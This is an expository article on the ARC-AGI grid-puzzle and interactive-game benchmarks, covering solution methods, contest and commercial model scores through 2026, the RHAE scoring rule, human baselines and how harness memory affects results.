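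Success on ARC-AGI-1 didn't carry over to ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, ARC Prize reported that the top models scored below 5% on it, though people had solved all its tasks. These scores were out of date within months, but at the time they looked like strong evidence that reasoning models still adapted poorly when a puzzle combined several rules.

### Refinement loops

In 2025, many of the best results came from refinement loops, in which a program generates a possible solution, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to improve it. The software engineer Jeremy Berman built an early one in 2024 and described it in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. His loop used a language model to write Python functions that transform the grids. He chose functions because he could test them on the examples, whereas he could not check an output grid for the test input without the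 answer.

Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a later version that had the model write instructions in English. Copies of the model Grok-4 followed each set of instructions on the example inputs, and the program scored the results. The most accurate instructions became the starting point for the next round, with up to 40 candidates per puzzle. English can express a rule such as "complete the pattern" without defining every detail, but the scores are less reliable because a copy may misapply good instructions.

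Another loop, from the company Poetiq, shows how much the method adds to the same model. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task. ARC Prize (2025) verified that Poetiq's loop raised the score to 54% at $31 per task. The loop did not change the model's weights, so the lower score had understated what the model could learn from the examples. However, the loop cost 38 times as much and brought the model only to about the level of the average human tester.

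The strongest commercial model without a refinement loop was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Reasoning models check and revise their ideas as they write, so they already do some of what such a loop does. This checking and revising isn't always necessary. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

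### Small networks and invented puzzles

Other researchers left out language models. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has only 7 million weights and learns from grid puzzles alone. It starts with a rough answer and keeps a separate set of numbers as working memory. At each step, it uses the puzzle and the current answer to update the memory several times, then revises the answer. It gives its final grid after up to 16 steps. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

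CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, learns from even less. It starts with 76,000 random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, which takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. A description that includes a rule for producing the outputs from the inputs can be much shorter than a list of every cell, and the same rule can then fill in the missing output. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% in ARC-AGI-2.

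These scores are low, but CompressARC has no experience of other puzzles, and its only priors are those that Liao and Gu built into the design. By Chollet's definition, it may be more intelligent than systems that score several times as high. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares systems by cost per task and finds that some with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. This measure differs from Chollet's because it doesn't count what a system learned beforehand.

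Most teams instead gave their networks as much practice as possible. According to NVIDIA, the team's employer, the 2025 contest winner, NVARC, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights. It combined test-time training with a large supply of artificial puzzles and reached 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network with 150 million weights, whose training data included four published collections of ARC-style puzzles and examples besides the original training set. That network cost about 1/57 as much to run as GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model that scored 34.2% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting, at $0.04 per task.

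Chollet had written that a good test should be impossible to practise for, and one of his controls was to choose tasks that seemed hard to generate artificially. This control weakened once programs and language models could generate new puzzles in bulk, because developers could then train systems to do well on ARC, much as they had on other tests.

The small networks show how narrow such skill can be. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that trained from scratch and produced all its answers in a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Its designers built in the grids' two-dimensional layout. The network solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2, even though both use the same format and draw on the same basic concepts. Combining eight such networks raised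 the scores to about 80% and 22%.

### A system with no neural network

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) returned to program search. Its system, AlexNot, uses no neural network. Like CompressARC, AlexNot looks for a short description, but it writes that description as a program people can read. It starts with a set of possible programs, changes and combines the better ones, and repeats. Hand-written pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge suggest which operations to try, so it doesn't have to search blindly as the 2020 systems did.

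AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's. They compare the score with the third-best result in the 2025 contest, 12.64%, but that result was on the private tasks, which AlexNot's developers could not have examined.

When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's system, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, up from the 24.03% that NVARC scored in 2025. AlexNot must therefore have solved some puzzles that the neural network missed. This makes it hard to argue that success on these puzzles requires anything like human understanding, or that only large-scale training can achieve it. But AlexNot's pattern detectors contain a lot of human knowledge about grids, and its score of 13% leaves most of the puzzles unsolved.

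### Why larger base models barely improved

GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*, base models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores by any method stayed around 34%. Larger models and more training text did little for these puzzles, although they had improved performance on nearly everything else.

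The methods that worked use more computation on each puzzle and use its examples to correct mistakes. Program search discards programs that give the wrong output on the examples. Test-time training reduces the error on held-out examples, and a reasoning model can test an idea on each example pair in turn. A base model has to start its answer before it can test its first idea. This is consistent with the theory of what a model can compute in a single forward pass.

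Berman's first loop used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which normally answered at once. By itself, the model solved about 14% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1. In the loop, it solved 53.6% with the same weights. It could already propose many of the right rules but needed repeated attempts and a way to identify the correct ones.

Practice also mattered. Reasoning models had much more training than earlier base models, o3 had seen the public puzzles, and the contest teams' models had practiced on artificial ones. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that reasoning models' training now covered ARC itself. Part of their evidence was that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' color code without being told it.

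CompressARC solves about a fifth of ARC-AGI-1 and very little of ARC-AGI-2, which gives a rough idea of what is possible without practice. The best scores are much higher because of some mixture of better search, general knowledge and familiarity with this type of puzzle, but the published results don't show how much each contributes.

Models that answered at once therefore did lag in adaptation, and the lag lasted through four years of rapid growth. But the same kind of network did much better once it could use intermediate steps, which shows that language models can adapt with fixed weights, contrary to what some people had inferred. Grid puzzles make this kind of adaptation unusually easy because every task comes with examples on which a model can test its ideas. By contrast, a person who wants a report in a new style may offer one vague instruction and no way to check the result.

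### The results of 2026

In July 2026, commercial models came close to solving both collections. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on each, at a low cost per task. Soon after, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Unlike the small specialized networks, Opus 5 did nearly as well on the second collection as on the first.

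The 2026 contest had the same 85% target on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Entries had to run within the computing limits of Kaggle, the site that hosts the contest. Yi-Chia Chen, who worked with Simon Frieder and the Austrian group Fields Model, scored 91.25% and won against 3,542 other teams. The previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. Three other teams also passed 85%, Faisal reports, and all the winning solutions are open source and can run offline.

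The table shows how the main methods compare, in percentages of tasks solved.

| Date | System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | Program search | about 20 | – |
| Late 2024 | The ARChitects, contest winner | Test-time training | 53.5 | – |
| December 2024 | o3, high computing | Reasoning | 87.5 | – |
| 2025 | TRM | Small recursive network | 45 | 8 |
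| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | Artificial puzzles and test-time training | – | 24.0 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning | – | 37.6 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Reasoning and refinement | – | 54 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning | 97.5 | 90.4 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | Open-source AI running offline | – | 91.25 |

The contest winners attempted private tasks and the commercial models attempted semi-private ones, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, Fields Model did as well as the leading commercial models, even though it had no internet access and its tasks had never been sent through any company's interface. This makes leaked test tasks a poor explanation for the high scores, but practice on similar puzzles could still explain them.

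At the end of 2025, ARC Prize wrote that reaching the 85% target was mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap would take new ideas. A year later, four teams had reached the target on limited hardware. Their results address computing efficiency, but no one has measured how much these systems had to learn beforehand compared with a person who has never seen such a puzzle.

Even small networks improved. One with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, more than the 2025 contest winner scored on the private tasks.

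In 2019, Chollet predicted that a program able to solve these puzzles as well as people could learn a wide range of other human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this prediction highly speculative and compared it to the 1970s hope that progress in computer chess would lead to general abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar objection, that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has acquired a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

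The puzzles also leave out learning by trial and error, which Chollet noted in 2019 is often part of real problem-solving. He suggested letting test-takers request new inputs and get feedback on their answers until they were reliably right, then scoring them by how much feedback they needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) announced that the 2026 contest would be the last to use the static puzzles. By then, the Foundation had built a test around unfamiliar games.

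## Interactive games: how ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

In a grid puzzle, the solver gets all the evidence at the start, in the form of example pairs. In most unfamiliar situations, people have to find the evidence themselves, for example by pressing a button or opening a door, and they may also have to work out the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test this kind of learning. It consists of 135 small video games with no instructions and no stated goal.

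A game also produces a record of every move, so the Foundation can measure how much experience a player needed to win, whereas it can only mark a puzzle answer right or wrong. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) calls this action efficiency and treats it as a measure of intelligence. Chollet had similarly suggested scoring test-takers by how much feedback they needed.

AI researchers had tested systems on Atari games for years. The Foundation objected on its early ARC-AGI-3 web page that this work had no truly hidden test set, ignored efficiency, and relied on knowledge that developers had built into their agents.

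### Four abilities

*ARC-AGI-3* describes four abilities that its games are meant to require. Exploration means getting information by acting. Modeling means using what one sees to form a general account of how the game works that can predict what will happen next. Goal-setting means deciding what to aim for without being told. Planning and execution means finding a series of moves that leads to the goal, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

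Liu, Warrier and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played (*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 2026). In a game called sc25, one player guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, drew it, and checked where the character ended up. When the character later landed somewhere unexpected, the player went back over earlier moves, tried other patterns, and then suggested that the character's size might affect the result.

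The abilities are hard to separate. Liu and colleagues found that 47% of people's moves pursued a goal, 9% only gathered information, and 28% did both. When people were looking for information, about half their moves tested a specific idea, and 41% explored without one. On 57 occasions, players did not know the level's goal. A low score on such a game therefore doesn't show which ability was missing.

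The study covers 144 completed playthroughs by 64 people, so it describes how successful players learn but not why others fail. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the labeling, and the researchers checked samples of its labels.

### The format

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Each game accepts some of seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. After a move, the game may show a short animation, such as an object sliding across the screen. Players can restart the current level at any time, but a restart counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

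Every game has at least six levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels introduce new rules and combine them with earlier ones. In bp35, for example, the player can move left if the next cell is clear, rises when gravity points up, and can remove a green support by clicking it.

As in the grid puzzles, the designers tried to rely only on Core Knowledge. They ruled out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things, and conventions such as green for "go". They gave the games four-character codes, like bp35, because a descriptive name might reveal how a game works.

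The Foundation publishes 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its contest. Hidden games therefore outnumber public ones by more than four to one in ARC-AGI-3, whereas public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one in ARC-AGI-2. The designers also made the hidden games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

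### Checks for novelty and luck

Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. To compare two of its own games, the Foundation checked whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. For example, games with separate solutions of 400 and 600 lines would fail the test if a single program of 500 lines or fewer could solve both.

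This test is lenient, because games can share many of their rules and still pass. A program that plays both games can also play either one alone, so if the second game needs at least 600 lines, no shared program can have only 500. If the test used the shortest possible programs, it would reject two games only if the same program solved both with nothing added.

The games also have some similarities to things players already know. Liu and colleagues found that people compared a game to something outside it in 37 of the 144 playthroughs. One person thought an object in bp35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but dropped the idea when it didn't work. Among AI agents, one compared lf52 to peg solitaire, and another used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbors, to interpret ft09. A good comparison reduces the need for exploration, so a player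 may need few moves partly because the game is less new to them.

The other danger was that an agent could win by luck. The Foundation released three preview games in July 2025 and found that random search could beat some of the designs. StochasticGoose, the winner of the preview contest, used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen. It completed 18 levels but needed 255,964 actions. In the game vc33, it began with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing.

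For the full version, the Foundation ran random players on every game. It required that these players complete no level in up to 50,000 moves, and no level after the tutorial in a million. The Foundation also mapped the states that each game could reach and estimated how often random play would win, with a limit of once in 10,000 tries. It lets some tutorial levels exceed this limit, such as the first level of ls20, which a random player beats once in 355 tries.

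### The scoring rule

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Let h be the number of moves in the human baseline for a level and a the number the agent took. If the agent completes the level, its score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and otherwise it is zero. An agent that takes as many moves as the baseline scores 1, and one that takes twice as many scores 0.25. Only actions in the game count. The agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

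Published versions of this formula differ on the cap. The formula in the April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.15² ≈ 1.32, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current scoring document, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, caps each level score at 1.15. *VISTA* (2026) gives the same rule from the official scoring program, and *OPINE-World* (2026) confirms it from the level scores on official scorecards. Under this rule, an agent reaches the cap with about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, and using even fewer moves doesn't raise its score.

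In the game score, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If an agent completes the first k of n levels, its score is

min( Σ_{l≤k} l / Σ_{l≤n} l , Σ_{l≤k} l·S_l / Σ_{l≤n} l )

The first part is the weighted share of levels completed. It caps the score for each game, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The total score is the average over all games.

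Take a game with five levels and a human baseline of 10 moves for each. The agent finishes four of them.

| Level | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4 and the weights to 15, so the agent scored 4/15, or 26.7%. The ceiling was 10/15, or 66.7%. The agent completed 80% of the levels but lost most of the credit for levels 3 and 4 because it took too many moves.

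To save money, the Foundation stops official runs when an agent has used five times the human baseline on a level. This would greatly lower the score of an agent that explores clumsily at first and then plays well. The levels come in a fixed order, so an agent stopped on level 2 never reaches the later levels, which have most of the weight. The Foundation considers the effect on scores negligible because a level completed more slowly than the cutoff would earn less than 4%, but that accounts only for the level where the agent is stopped.

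RHAE partly solves a problem that Chollet left open in 2019, which is how to measure a learner's experience. It counts the experience a player gains inside the game, but not the knowledge the player already had.

### How people did

The Foundation recruited members of the public to play at a testing center in San Francisco, without telling them that the test was related to AI. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They got one attempt at each game and no instructions beyond the available actions. After 20 minutes on a game, the staff asked them to finish, and after 30 minutes they had to stop. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which released the data for the public games, reports 458 participants.

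About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Among the public games, all ten players completed r11l, 6 of 13 completed ls20, and 2 of 14 completed bp35. Altogether, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

This figure probably understates what people can do. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed gave up long before the time limit. Participants were paid $5 for each game they solved, which gave them a reason to move on to an easier one. On the other hand, the Foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, and including them would have lowered the figure. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones.

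The Foundation has not published the average person's score under the rule it applies to AI, but its data imply an upper limit. In the game ft09, four of the ten players completed all six levels, and the others completed 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. If all ten had been at least as efficient as the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been 46%. The same calculation for all 25 public games gives an average of at most about 64%.

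The true average must be lower, because many players took more moves than the baseline. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user estimated it at 40% to 80% by reading values from the Foundation's graphs with Claude's help. The average for the public games can't be above about 60%, which narrows the range to roughly 40% to 60%, though the 40% is only a rough reading of the graphs.

### Who sets the human baseline

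When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among about ten first-time players, and an agent could score at most 100% on a level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The Foundation left out the best player to avoid outliers. But the second-best result is still far from typical, and a different person could be second on every level. To score 100% overall, an agent had to match a combined player who might be better than any real one.

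The Foundation came to accept part of this criticism. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution, so a very good baseline mostly reflected luck. The Foundation also noticed that someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the new rules to April 14. The baseline is now the upper median of the players who completed the level, so it is the third-best player if four or five people completed it. The cap rose from 1.0 to 1.15, so a strong score on one level can make up for a slightly weak score on another. If the second-best player took 10 moves and the upper-median player took 15, an agent that also took 15 would score 44% on that level under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

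According to ARC Prize, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The Foundation also replaced 15 of the public games with new versions on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) calculates that the baselines for those games rose from 9,215 moves in total to 10,253. The baseline became more generous in eleven games, became stricter in two and hardly changed in two. Scores on the public games before and after that date are therefore not quite comparable.

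The new baseline still describes successful players, because the median for each level excludes people who failed it. This matters most at the end of a game. Only two or three people finished bp35, sp80, g50t, ka59 and su15, and the upper median of two or three players is second place. For the final level of these games, which has the greatest weight, the new rule therefore picks the same baseline player as the old one. Finishing second of three is much less remarkable than finishing second of ten, but with so few players, one unusual run can decide the baseline.

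As momom2 points out, the baseline player may also have come close to the shortest possible solution on some levels and wandered around on others. Matching the baseline would then require almost perfect play on some levels but only average play on others.

### The squared penalty

Squaring the ratio exaggerates small differences near human level and shrinks large differences far below it. An agent that goes from ten times the baseline number of moves to five times raises its score on a level from 1% to 4%, while one that goes from twice the baseline to matching it rises from 25% to 100%. momom2 sees no good reason for this and concludes that the score is very informative only for agents close to human performance.

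The Foundation replies that without squaring, an agent could take twice as many moves as a person and still get half the credit, which it considers too generous to brute force. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the rule as a quadratic penalty on exploration, because a careful test of an unfamiliar object uses as many moves as a blind click. The human baselines also include exploration, since they come from first attempts.

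The single score also combines two kinds of failure, completing levels slowly and not completing them. The agent in the worked example scored 26.7% by completing four levels, two of them slowly. Another agent might complete the first three levels in 10, 10 and 17 moves, get stuck on the fourth, and score 26.9%. Only the level-by-level results show that these agents have different weaknesses.

However, the penalty can't explain the very low scores at launch. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, so every completed level earns at least 4% under the current rule. The best model in the April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* scored 0.5%, so it could have completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. Squaring exaggerated the gap between models and people, but most of the gap came from levels the models never finished.

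### "Humans score 100%"

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two numbers measure different things. The AI figure is an RHAE score, while the human figure means only that at least two people completed each game. The 100% human figure reported for ARC-AGI-2 had the same kind of basis, and the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* had already objected to it.

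The Foundation can reply that its tests support its stated claim, that people with no training can solve every game. The tests also support the conclusion that people were far ahead of models in March 2026, because even a 40% average is far above 0.26%. The choice of human figure matters more once models do well. On the public games, a model that scores 65% has already beaten the average tester.

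A model that scores 100% has also done more than an average person. It has completed every level of every game, mostly in no more moves than the median successful player. No participant in the study did this, because each tried only about nine games in a session.

### The ban on tailored harnesses

Every model on the official leaderboard gets the same short prompt. The prompt says that the model is playing a game and should try to win, and that its reply will carry over to the next turn. It doesn't mention that fewer moves are better. The Foundation provides no tools, although a company's model may use its own behind the online interface.

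The Foundation excludes harnesses designed for these games because it wants to measure what a model can work out for itself rather than what the harness's developers worked out. To show that a high score on the public games can mean little, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also found that a harness from Duke University raised one model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize lists tailored systems separately on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where one called Tycho has a score of 100% on the public games.

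momom2 compares this to banning written reasoning on ARC-AGI-1, arguing that a harness is the obvious next step for such tasks and that models will soon learn to build their own. According to The Decoder, Chollet answers that general intelligence means handling a new task independently, so if ordinary people can play these games without instructions or tools, an AI with general intelligence shouldn't need specially written help.

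Chollet's answer works well against a harness that contains strategies for the games, but less well against one that only improves the model's memory. Human players remember their previous move and why they made it. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup discarded its model's earlier reasoning. Retaining that reasoning gives the model no information about the games. Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported results both with its own minimal setup and with the memory features each model's provider designed for it.

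As with the grid puzzles, a person sees a colored picture, while a model may have to read the screen as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that models are limited more by perceiving these grids than by planning. The Foundation had ruled out perception as the limiting factor because a model in the Duke harness could nearly master a game through the same interface. But that harness let the model run Python code to extract and transform what it had seen, which may have made up for poor perception. The Duke result shows that the interface provides enough information to solve that game, but not that a model without such tools can see what a person sees at a glance.

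## ARC-AGI-3 results from March to December 2026

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games, but at most 62.7% on the same games with a harness that preserved less of what it had worked out.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates these two setups. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes older context that grows too long instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. The table shows the main official scores of 2026, in percent.

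| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | below 1 | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 (probably) |
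| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The Standard scores from October and November come from Faisal. ARC Prize's dated list, *Results*, gives one score per model without naming the setup. Its scores for the two Astra models and Argon match their Provider Adapter scores, so the 97.72% it lists for Fable 5.2 is probably a Provider Adapter score too.

Scores rose steeply even before the second harness existed. Alberto reports a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, between those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5 then scored almost four times as high as Sol. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan with less guidance. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before.

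In these results, only a few leading models show this ability, and success on grid puzzles doesn't predict it. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In September and October, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% on the games, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. Some of these models might do better with more memory.

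### How models failed in May

A score below 1% doesn't show whether a model overlooks what happens on the screen, misunderstands it or plans badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs on the public games. The Foundation's staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in normal tests, so they analyzed separate runs in which it had to describe its thinking more explicitly.

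Most often, the models identified an effect but missed the rule behind it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the top left corner. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move, and had observed another key pour or dip the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

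The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 explained cd82 in terms of falling sand and Flood-It, a color-filling game. It mistook ls20, which involves key combinations, for Breakout, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its reasoning about whether the object in the middle was the ball. Human players make such comparisons too. One took an object in bp35 for a Mario pipe but dropped the idea when it failed, whereas the models kept making moves based on theirs.

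The third failure was winning a level with a wrong theory of how the game works. The game ka59 starts with two characters and two target outlines, and the player can switch between the characters. Opus 4.7 recognized the layout and finished the first level in 37 moves, even though it misinterpreted clicking as teleporting the active character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus 4.7 kept its theory, inferred that clicking each target would fill it, and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game because early levels count for little.

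In ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the two outlines and the second character but never committed to a plan based on them. In ar25, a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The Foundation concluded that Opus 4.7 summed up its observations in a confident but wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 hardly managed to sum them up at all.

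These cases look like failures to learn, and some surely were. In cd82, for example, Opus 4.7 needed to connect only two observations, made two moves apart. But in ka59, people did less well than "humans score 100%" suggests, since only two or three testers finished the game. All the official scores also came from a harness that made learning over a long game harder than necessary.

### What the harness threw away

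OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, because the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In July, OpenAI examined some of the runs and traced much of the model's confusion to two features of the official harness.

The first concerned the model's private reasoning, which the harness discarded after each turn. At each turn, the model received the board, reasoned privately and sent a move with a brief note. On the next turn, its input included its earlier moves and notes but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to interpret the game again before every move.

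The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Boards make up nearly all of this text, and a board of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about the last 42 boards. In the 15 public games that the Foundation revised in April, the human baselines average almost 700 moves per game. If a model played at that pace, the harness would delete the tutorial from its history long before the final levels, which combine the tutorial's rules with later ones.

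OpenAI changed both features with general settings that it also uses in its own products. One setting kept the private reasoning in the conversation, and the other replaced deletion with compaction. The weights stayed the same, so only c changed in f(w, c).

With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Its score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester from the Foundation's gameplay logs. Other figures imply a human average of roughly 40% to 60%.

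OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with these settings. The Decoder reported that this put Sol ahead of Opus 5, at 30.2%, but Opus 5's official score is for the semi-private games, which are harder. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

The memory finding makes the May failures harder to interpret. In ar25, Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement by its fourth move. On the second level, at move 227, it discovered that the player could move the mirror's axis, but then began following imaginary rules about punching holes. A model that can't see its earlier reasoning may easily make this kind of mistake. The failure in cd82 is harder to blame on the harness, because the sixth move is well within the last 42 boards and the two facts would have fitted into a short note.

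### Learning or remembering

The Foundation's tests of GPT-6 Astra are easier to interpret because they vary the harness and the amount of reasoning separately. The Foundation ran Astra on the semi-private games with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The table gives the scores and the average cost per game (the total divided by 55).

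| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost per game | Provider Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference to Astra's score. Even at "none", Astra scored 96.7%, which requires finishing nearly every level in about as few moves as the human baseline. It would have lost most of those points if it had tried buttons at random until something worked.

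At the "none" setting, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the increase from 35.2% to 96.7% presumably comes from a better record of the boards, the moves and what the model wrote. This also fits the theory of what a network can compute in one pass, because the model gets a new pass for every move and can build on the results of earlier passes if the history is preserved. However, Astra at "none" is not a base model, because its weights retain the reasoning skills from OpenAI's earlier training.

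With the Standard harness, the effort setting made a large difference, probably because reasoning before a move partly made up for the earlier reasoning the harness had discarded. Unexpectedly, "low" effort did worse than "none". A model without hidden reasoning may do more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps, while a model with a little hidden reasoning may do that thinking where the harness discards it. The Foundation does not explain the difference, which could also be due to chance because each setting was run only once.

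Astra's main problem under the Standard harness was memory, since the same model, with unchanged weights, learned the rules of nearly every game when it had an adequate record. Memory was only part of the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still scored well under half the available points on the easier public games after OpenAI fixed the settings. Astra also beat Sol by 55 points under the Standard harness, so OpenAI's models must have become much better between July and September at learning these games, at keeping notes about them, or both.

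Constantin (2026) is titled *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The best answer to that objection is that a harness with retained reasoning and compaction took Sol to 38.3%, so those features alone don't produce 99.9%. The objection is stronger against the way people quote the result. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without giving a Standard score beside it.

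### Whether the Standard harness is a fair test

The Foundation defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve each game, so the model only has to decide what to write down. The Foundation thinks a future AGI should manage under these conditions. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a current model can earn most of the available score with notes alone.

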